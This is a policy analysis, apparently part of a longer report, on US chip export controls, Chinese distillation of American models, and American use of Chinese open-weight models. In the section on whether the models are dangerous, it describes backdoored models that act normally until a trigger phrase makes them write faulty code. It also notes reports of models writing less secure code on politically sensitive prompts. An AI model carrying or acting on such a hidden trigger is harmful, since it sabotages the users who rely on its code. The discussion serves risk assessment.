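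The AI OVERWATCH Act would change less than its supporters suggest, at least at first. The US government does not license Blackwell chips for China now, and under the Act it could still license the H200 case by case. The Act would mainly stop the President from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade deal.

The Chip Security Act would make smuggling harder, because a chip that turned up in Shenzhen instead of Singapore would be detectable. It would do little about remote access, because a chip can be in the Malaysian data centre the exporter declared even if all of its users are in China.

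The Remote Access Security Act is the most relevant of the four to rented computing, but it is not part of the defence package. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies* reported that the House had passed it. BIS's November rule depends on its power over exported chips, so the rule could not easily extend to chips in American data centres. The bill would settle whether controls can cover those chips, and would also make the existing rule harder to challenge in court. Morrison Foerster already calls some of the rule's legal claims about earlier rentals "contestable". Some members may still see less need for the bill now that BIS has acted on its own.

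### Do the controls cost more than they achieve?

American companies lose business because of the controls. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* cites an April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls impose significant costs on the American companies whose technology they are supposed to protect. Those companies then have less to spend on research. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued to Trump that American companies can hold back their Chinese rivals only if they are allowed to compete with them abroad.

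The House Select Committee replies that Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. TSMC can't package enough AI chips to meet demand, and all three major makers of high-bandwidth memory expected to run short in 2026. A chip that doesn't go to China therefore goes to another customer. This argument is convincing for AI chips while the shortage lasts, but not for chipmaking equipment, the Asia Society's main worry. In 2024 China bought 70 per cent of the Dutch company ASML's deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, up from 26 per cent in 2022. Equipment makers could not easily find other buyers for that many machines, so the MATCH Act would probably cost them more than the remote-access rule costs Nvidia.

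Critics also argue that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. China had this goal long before the controls, in its Made in China 2025 plan, and Xi repeated it in April 2025. The committee concludes that American policy should not help China through the years before its own chips are good enough. But the controls send Huawei customers that a government plan alone would not. Alibaba and ByteDance would rather buy Nvidia's chips, and when they can't, they buy from Huawei, which gives it the money and practical experience it needs to improve. The controls therefore probably speed up Chinese chipmaking somewhat. Whether a larger American lead now is worth stronger Chinese competition in the 2030s depends, like the value of any short lead, on how soon AI speeds up its own development.

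Beijing made a different objection in July, when Congress moved to include the chip bills in the defence bill. It denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Washington's allies have some reason to share this concern, because the MATCH Act would let the United States restrict their companies' sales if the allies did not agree to do so themselves.

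The most important objection for distillation is that Washington does not enforce its rules well enough. Nvidia sold H800s and H20s freely for long periods, Huawei obtained millions of components through a front company, and the public learned about Megaspeed only after years of trade. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, acknowledged the problem when he welcomed the November rule, saying that China had exploited loopholes "for years" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

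Export controls still limit Chinese developers' access to chips, despite leaks. Smuggled chips are expensive, arrive unpredictably and come without the manufacturer's support, so Chinese developers get fewer than they could have bought openly. Chips in a data centre are also easier to monitor than accounts on an API. A few hundred B200s need a building, a large supply of electricity and an operator with a reputation to lose, while a reseller can open a new Claude account within minutes. But the November rule has the same weakness as identity checks on API customers, because the company that signs the contract may pass the computing power on to someone in China.

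## What can be done about distilled models that are already public?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them. At four bits per parameter, even the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes, so a copy fits on an external hard drive, and it works without help from Moonshot. US officials accept that they can't realistically remove or block models that people have already downloaded and run themselves, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls still work at certain chokepoints, but that developers lose control of a model when they publish it.

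Identity checks and chip limits can therefore slow only later models. The US government can still influence whether American organisations use a model that is already public, whether their customers know they use it, and whether there is a good American alternative.

### How widely do Americans use Chinese models?

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee questioned three American companies and published their findings on 20 November 2026. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product, on a base model from Moonshot. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had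 deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

Twenty-five families at $5,000 each would cost $125,000, a small sum for a company that size, though the real total may be much higher. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

Broader measurements are weaker evidence about the United States than they seem. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. That figure isn't limited to American users, and a company may download a model once and use it heavily. According to Open Source For You, Chinese models also account for 45 to 46 per cent of the business tokens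 that pass through OpenRouter, an aggregator. That figure excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies like Airbnb that run a downloaded model themselves.

Users have practical reasons for choosing these models. Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, told Lambert that he uses GLM-5.2 for clean-up and other routine coding because his company's own copy is very fast. He found Kimi K3's code simpler and easier to read than code from OpenAI's Codex, but Codex then caught unusual cases that K3 had missed. Lambert and Brand also describe a growing business in fine-tuning Qwen and GLM for specialised tasks. The owner of a closed model may not allow such fine-tuning or may charge more for it.

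### How capability returns to American developers

American developers also use Chinese models as teachers. Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then began supervised fine-tuning with text generated by Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Thinking Machines could do this lawfully because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights. The terms for Claude and GPT forbid using their answers this way.

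If Kimi learned from Claude, some of Claude's ability may have passed through it to Inkling. The public evidence doesn't show how much, if any, of Kimi K2.5's ability came from American models. Sequoia thinks the amount matters less than the existence of this route, which can reward a Chinese company for breaking terms of service that American developers obey.

As a venture capital firm, Sequoia has an interest in start-ups having cheap teacher models. But the problem it describes is real, and stricter enforcement against only American developers would make it worse. American companies also help Chinese ones lawfully. The House committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese developers.

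### Are the models dangerous to use?

When the House investigation began in April, its chairmen said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Critics like them worry about where users' data goes and what may be hidden in the models.

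The risk to data depends mostly on where a model runs. DeepSeek's own app sends prompts to servers in China, where the authorities have broad powers to demand the data. Running DeepSeek's weights on an American server avoids this transfer, and the House committees acknowledge that doing so substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

Hidden flaws are harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, then write faulty code. Sequoia says this behaviour can survive later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that even with the weights, no one can prove it is absent. Sequoia does not allege that any Chinese model has such a backdoor. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This is a real defect, but it could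 be a side effect of training a model to avoid those topics. The files that come with the weights can also be dangerous. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in widely used model-loading software that let a malicious configuration file run code on the user's computer.

Many American technology companies think the benefits outweigh these risks. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. He also has a commercial interest, since every company that runs its own copy of a model needs chips. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the Washington Post that licensing and containing open models would betray the free-market principles behind American innovation. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access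 to open-weight models, saying their benefits include lower AI costs in many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Just Security noted that an industry letter in July defended open-weight models without mentioning China.

Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thinks companies will always neglect security to save money at the start (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). This is a fair objection to leaving the choice entirely to buyers, because a company that saves money on a cheap model doesn't bear the whole loss if its customers are harmed. But the objection is much stronger for a power grid than for a system that summarises complaints about holiday rentals.

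The table compares the main proposals for dealing with these models.

| Option | Supporters include | Main cost | Effect on the incentive to distil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use | House committee chairmen | Agencies and contractors must find and replace the models | Very small |
| Ban on all US use | Senator Josh Hawley, some officials | Higher prices, and fewer teachers for American developers | Small |
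| Disclosure of base models | Scott Bessent, Fedasiuk | Tracing models through several suppliers | Small |
| Support for American open models | House committee chairmen, Fedasiuk | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Less need for false accounts, but not less copying |

### Banning the models

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has already ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products from their systems. Private businesses and individuals can still use the products under the order, which was published on 20 October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

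Agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days. The order is dated 24 July, so on a literal reading that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the days.

The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase that could be hard to interpret. A similar order against Moonshot would clearly cover Cursor's Composer 2, which contains Kimi's weights. It is less clear whether such an order would cover Inkling, which was trained on text generated by Kimi but contains none of its weights.

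The House chairmen want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models, to federal contract work and to high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for government. A bipartisan bill from 2025 would have barred Chinese AI from federal agencies except for research and counterterrorism, as SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reported. These limits could also influence private buyers. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect cloud providers and software companies to consider the DeepSeek order when choosing models. Suppliers that sell to both government and business may prefer to maintain one version of their product.

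A ban on all American use would go much further. Hawley's 2025 bill would have prohibited imports of Chinese AI technology and intellectual property starting 180 days after it became law. In July 2026 the Trump administration showed signs that it might ban the most advanced Chinese models, a move that could strengthen the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The administration had not banned them by early December.

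Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC, in an article excerpted on Slashdot, that completely banning China's open models is impossible. But the government could enforce a ban on commercial use of the largest models fairly well. Brand says K3 needs a whole server of Nvidia's newest chips just to load its weights, and only a limited number of companies can offer the public a model that size. A ban would be almost impossible to enforce for a small model that runs on a laptop.

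A ban on American use would also do little to stop foreign attackers. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House chairmen present this as a warning to the United States, but an attacker who breaks into banks is unlikely to obey a rule about which model to use. The ban would, however, stop American companies from using the same models to test their own defences.

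The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The models are also hard to find, since a company can rename one and build it into a product. But DoorDash's answers suggest that most are far easier to replace than equipment on a radio mast. The main drawback of a ban would be higher running costs, which are hard to estimate because a Chinese model's low list price doesn't always make the finished work cheaper. In the Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts said that American pressure on users would raise costs for companies and consumers.

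Neither kind of ban gives developers much reason to stop distilling. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, so they would lose no direct revenue if both companies stopped using their models. Developers may have more to lose in future, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a ban on all Chinese models would also apply to a developer that had never sent Claude a request. The DHS order against DeepSeek is based on data collection and security flaws and doesn't cite the distillation advisory, so DeepSeek could not escape it by stopping distillation.

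Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, wherever it comes from, should have to pass safety tests to enter the American market. This would give Chinese developers a reason to improve their safeguards, but they could pass the tests and still distil. An open-weight model might also pass and then lose its safeguards when a user retrained it.

### Telling customers what they are using

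Anysphere's use of a Moonshot model became public only because an independent developer identified it. Fedasiuk wants the Federal Trade Commission to require every AI service in the United States to disclose its base model's origin and where it processes users' data. He compares this to a nutrition label and says Treasury Secretary Bessent has previewed the idea. The House committees propose a similar "AI bill of materials", which would list the models in a product.

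A disclosure rule would cost much less than a ban. A company that runs one model on its own servers already knows most of what it would have to disclose. A company whose software supplier rents a model from someone else would have to ask both and keep its records up to date. An agency can't remove a DeepSeek model it doesn't know it has, so disclosure would also make procurement limits enforceable.

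Fedasiuk admits that disclosure will catch negligent companies but not indifferent ones, and that start-ups will keep buying what is cheap. A label that named only the base model would also miss part of the circular flow. Composer 2's label would mention Moonshot, but Inkling's would not, because Thinking Machines trained its own base model. Listing every teacher model would be more complete, but developers mix text from many sources and may not know which model wrote it. Disclosure would discourage distillation only if many customers refused to buy models whose developers were accused of it, but the companies in the House investigation chose Chinese models for their price and quality.

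### Building American alternatives

The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls on the government to make safer American open models a national priority. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

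Fedasiuk suggests giving open-model developers computing time through the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme for researchers, if they publish under permissive licences. He also wants the Pentagon to promise to buy hosting and support for American open models, as it once guaranteed a market for early computer chips. A government task force put the cost of the full programme at $2.6 billion over six years, not including any addition for open models. That is about $430 million a year, shared among many projects, whereas Moonshot alone raised $2 billion in May. Public money on this scale could support good small models and shared training data, but the largest models would still depend on private investors.

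The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. Safe harbours usually protect people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions, so this would cost taxpayers less than a subsidy. Lambert advises open-model developers to concentrate on models that are easy to fine-tune for real tasks, which he thinks will attract more users than the best test scores. Building such models would also cost a public programme less than trying to match Claude.

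American alternatives would make users less dependent on decisions in Beijing. Xi committed China to open source in a July speech, but Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If they restricted access, American products built on Qwen or Kimi would keep working but gradually fall behind.

A strong American open model would do little to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, but it would let them do so openly, as they already can with gpt-oss-20b as a teacher. Fraud would probably decline, but capability would still pass to China, and more cheaply than before.

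Sequoia's plan for licensed teachers faces the same difficulty. Under the plan, frontier companies would sell verified Western developers the right to train on their models' answers, with audits, limits on dangerous skills and perhaps a delay. If the answers came from models six months old and the buyer took three months to train and release an open model, that model would be about nine months behind the frontier, while most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. Chinese developers would learn little from it, but American businesses would have little reason to prefer it to Kimi or GLM. Without the six-month delay, the model would be good enough to compete, but Chinese developers could also learn from it. Sequoia would also allow licences for models that stay private, which would avoid this problem but leave American users with no more open models than they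 have now.

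## What effect have the restrictions of 2026 had so far?

If the restrictions were slowing Chinese developers, their major releases would become less frequent, their models would fall further behind American models released in the same month, or each model would cost more to develop. The months since September 2026 allow an early check, because American companies were tightening their defences against distillation and the BIS rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November.

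The check is imperfect because the restrictions take time to have an effect. A developer that releases a model in October collected the training data and rented the chips months earlier. Existing rentals to Chinese companies can continue without a licence until February, so by early December the chip rule had mostly changed people's expectations and plans.

### Two delayed flagships

On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.ai had not released its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month as planned. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.2. The Business Times' version of the story attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new limits on computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

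Moonshot has not missed a release date yet. It announced Kimi K3 in July and usually leaves six months between major releases, so K4 would not be due until January. If the loss of its overseas computing doubled that interval, K4 would move to about the middle of 2027, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Z.ai's delay was also short when Reuters reported it, since November still had four days left.

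The claims about what caused the delays rest on very few people, all anonymous. Two told Reuters that Z.ai had planned a November release, but only one of them blamed the defences against distillation. One person familiar with Moonshot said that such defences had slowed its work too. Neither company immediately commented. Many outlets repeated the story, but this adds little evidence. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German account that draws on Reuters and The Information, notes that all the details come from insiders.

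Nearly everyone involved has a reason to favour this account. OpenAI and Anthropic want people to believe that their defences work, particularly after critics called their APIs porous. The US government can cite the delays as proof that its new rule matters. An insider at a Chinese developer may prefer to blame the US for a late model, or may hope that the Chinese government will respond by providing more chips and money.

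The source's claim that better defences delayed GLM-5.5 implies that Z.ai had been relying on American models' answers, which is what the American agencies accuse it of. This makes the claim more credible, because people seldom invent an excuse that supports the case against their own company. However, Reuters did not say whether the source worked at Z.ai, and an investor or a former employee would have less to lose.

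GLM-5.5 could also be late for ordinary reasons. Training a model four times as large as the last one creates new engineering problems, and Z.ai may not want to launch a flagship that scores below a rival's latest model. Ahmed lists China's still-maturing chip systems as another reason Chinese models may fall behind. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, and if it is training GLM-5.5 there, some of the delay may come from moving to unfamiliar hardware. That part of the delay would be an indirect effect of export controls, not of better defences against distillation.

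### The releases that continued

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days after announcing K3. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. He added that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier, though Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until 4 November.

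The table compares K3.1 Pro with its predecessor and Opus 5.5. The scores are Artificial Analysis's own, as reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 (July) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 44 | 55 | 58 |
| AutomationBench-AA (work in business software) | 58% | 73% | 70% |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks, Elo rating) | 1,534 | 1,846 | 1,866 |
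| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23% | 25% | 32% |

K3.1 Pro improved most on long, multi-step tasks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 13 to 67 per cent. The model gained much less on hard science questions. In Moonshot's own comparison, which mixes results from different test conditions, it scored 38.1 on scientific computing tasks, compared with 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

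Moonshot had not slowed down by October. We can't infer much about the chip rule from this, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training. Moonshot did not have to pre-train a new base model, and pre-training is the stage that the limit on rented chips would hurt most.

The release is harder to interpret as evidence about distillation. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, almost seven times as many as in its February report. If Moonshot used those answers to train K3.1 Pro, it could have collected them before the defences improved. Training on Claude's answers would likely produce a large gain in agentic work, but so could Moonshot's own reinforcement learning.

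The cybersecurity scores are more informative. K3.1 Pro scored 95 per cent on CyberGym-E2E-AA, up from 58 per cent for K3. Claude Fable's safeguards block most cyberattack requests, so Moonshot probably didn't get this improvement by copying Fable. It may have used a model with weaker safeguards, but the result suggests that Moonshot can make large gains without the best American model as a teacher. Moonshot also fixed much of K3's weakness at cyberattacks within about three months, which makes it less likely that K3 was weak because its teacher refused to demonstrate them.

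By early December K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*. The gap had been 3 points in October. It widened because American companies released stronger models while Moonshot was between releases, not because Moonshot suddenly slowed down. Moonshot gained 11 points in the 99 days between K3 and K3.1 Pro, and at that pace the December gap would take about three and a half months to close if the best closed models stood still. This estimate is crude because points near the top of the index may be harder to gain, but it gives no sign that the gap is already wider than the four to eight months in most earlier estimates.

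Z.ai also kept releasing models, though more slowly. GLM-5.1 came out in early April, GLM-5.2 ten weeks later and GLM-5.3 in August. GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November, at least 12 weeks after GLM-5.3. This is the only release interval that clearly grew, and GLM-5.4 needed more development than a routine update. It can interpret images, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), and it uses a new design called a looped transformer.

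A looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers several times, whereas an ordinary model uses each layer once. This makes the model effectively deeper without adding parameters. Z.ai says the design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 375 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 terabytes for a 3-trillion-parameter model. This saving is useful in China, which can't easily buy high-bandwidth memory. But every extra pass takes more computation, so the design helps less when a developer is short of processing power. American developers with no such shortage also use it. Willison (2026) pointed out in *GLM-5.4* that Thinking Machines released a looped model three days before Z.ai did.

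Z.ai itself claims that GLM-5.4 matches much larger models. Willison, who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, found GLM-5.4's drawings similar in quality to GLM-5.3's, but this playful test of a single skill can't settle whether the claim is true. GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August, ranking eighth among the 181 models in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. That score isn't comparable with K3.1 Pro's 55 because it came from an older version of the index with easier tests. Z.ai is withholding GLM-5.4's weights until it finishes what it calls "safety hardening", so other developers can't download the model yet.

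No developer has published figures that would show whether models now cost more to develop, and the prices users pay are a poor substitute. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3. Z.ai's models became more expensive to use over the summer. A task on the index cost about $0.46 with GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), and $0.68 with GLM-5.3. Z.ai charged the same price per token for both, so GLM-5.3 cost more mainly because it used more tokens. Neither company's price change shows what it spent on training.

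### New teachers

According to Reuters' source, Moonshot has started to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to copy. The source said Google's and Meta's latest releases made them attractive substitutes. If this is accurate, the defences at OpenAI and Anthropic are working, but they are also driving distillers to competitors. Google shares information about distillers with both companies, so it should know what to look for.

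Moonshot may lose little by switching. Google's newest models may well be stronger than K3.1 Pro. Meta's Muse Wonder scored below K3.1 Pro in October, but it could still be a useful teacher. In the experiments on small models, the strongest model was often not the best teacher, and Muse Wonder would need to be better only at the particular skills Moonshot wanted to copy.

Distilling from an open-weight model would remove the risk of losing access, but there is little evidence that the accused companies have made such models their main replacement for Claude. Moonshot's reported choice suggests that it still expects to learn something from American models that it can't get from GLM or DeepSeek.

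Chinese researchers are also finding better ways to use the answers they get from US models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which reports Reuters' review of Chinese papers and patents, describes increasingly sophisticated methods and presents them partly as a way to offset the limits on chips. A developer that gets more from each answer can collect fewer of them, which makes the copying harder for American companies to detect.

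### New places to compute

Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3. If that is right, Moonshot badly needs a replacement for them. Europe can provide only part of it, because the BIS rule applies there too. Pre-training K4 below the rule's limit would be very slow, so Moonshot would need a European operator with a licence.

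Z.ai is less exposed to the new rule because it has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and has had almost two years to prepare to work without American chips. Judging by its data centre, it seems to have used some of that time well. If GLM-5.5 shows that Chinese chips can train a 3-trillion-parameter model, that will be important even if the model arrives late.

Owners of data centres in Asia are adapting too, by trying to rent their capacity to American customers, according to the chief executive of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, links this to a fall in the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chips. An hour on one chip cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, about 7 per cent less.

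Chinese tenants leaving or holding off on new contracts could explain the fall in prices. But BIS announced the rule only on 16 November, and comparing prices on two dates can't show how much of the drop came before that. New chips coming onto the market could also have lowered the price. If American companies take over the capacity, the rule will slightly increase their computing power as well as reduce China's.

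Southeast Asia has a lot at stake because Chinese companies dominate its market for rented AI computing, according to Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. Malaysia alone attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. This investment came before the rule, so the figure indicates Malaysia's exposure rather than its losses. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that investors and lenders are now reassessing projects that depend on Chinese demand.

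The Malaysian authorities have responded by advising data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on American blacklists, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). This helps Washington, which can't inspect every building in Johor itself. But it is only advice, and it names specific companies, so a Chinese developer can look for another middleman that is not on a list. Alibaba, for example, reportedly used Nvidia chips in Johor that a company called Speedmatrix operated for it.

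### Would losing access be a temporary setback?

About four months after Anthropic's February report, Kevin Xu predicted that an end to distillation would set some Chinese developers back for a while and that "life moves on". He expected independent companies to suffer most, because they have fewer other sources of data than Alibaba or ByteDance. In Interconnected, he argued that Chinese suppliers of human-written data will appear once there is enough demand, because the business is easy to enter. He considered developing this supply far easier than building advanced lithography machines.

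The two delays fit his forecast, since Z.ai and Moonshot are independent. But DeepSeek, also independent, released an updated V4.1 Flash in October that scored well on cybersecurity, so not all independent companies seem to be struggling. Two companies are also too few to establish a pattern, particularly when reporters may have had better sources at those two than at Alibaba or ByteDance.

The chip rule makes the comparison even harder. Moonshot is vulnerable partly because it rents computing abroad, which is unrelated to a shortage of data. Alibaba and ByteDance also rent abroad on a very large scale. If they also fall behind next year, a lack of chips will be a more likely cause than the loss of Claude, and Xu's distinction between independent companies and the rest will not help predict which companies suffer.

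It is still unclear whether the setback is temporary. Xu imagined that the shortcut would be closed for good, but it is still open if Moonshot can switch from Claude to Gemini. His alternative also needs time. One Chinese team told him that it had wasted money on local data suppliers because their quality was so poor. Nobody has yet shown that data from newer suppliers can replace what the developers got from Claude. GLM-5.5 will be a better test, because its developer reportedly had to finish it with less help from American models. A strong GLM-5.5 in early 2027 would support Xu, while one that trailed further behind than GLM-5.2 did would count against him.

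Xu also suggested that the United States might be better able to keep a competitor behind by allowing some distillation. He reasoned that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. This is not literally true, since students have outperformed their teachers in several experiments. It is also hard to reconcile with K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot did learn from Claude Fable, as Kratsios alleged, its next model still scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 in October. Xu partly concedes this when he writes that hard-working developers end up ahead of the teacher whether or not it keeps teaching.

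A better version of his argument is that tolerating some distillation would keep Chinese developers dependent on a source that American companies could later cut off. A company that can get good answers cheaply from Claude has less reason to pay for its own data or build the skills to train models without distillation. This would serve American interests only if the delay to China's own data industry were worth more than the months that distillation saves on each model.

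So far the evidence does not favour that trade. New Chinese data suppliers were appearing by July, while developers could still get Claude's answers in large quantities, so access to Claude did not stop the industry from forming. Moonshot also invested in its own research throughout, as K3's technical innovations show. Dependence may have slowed these efforts somewhat, but the companies accused of distilling the most were building alternatives at the same time.
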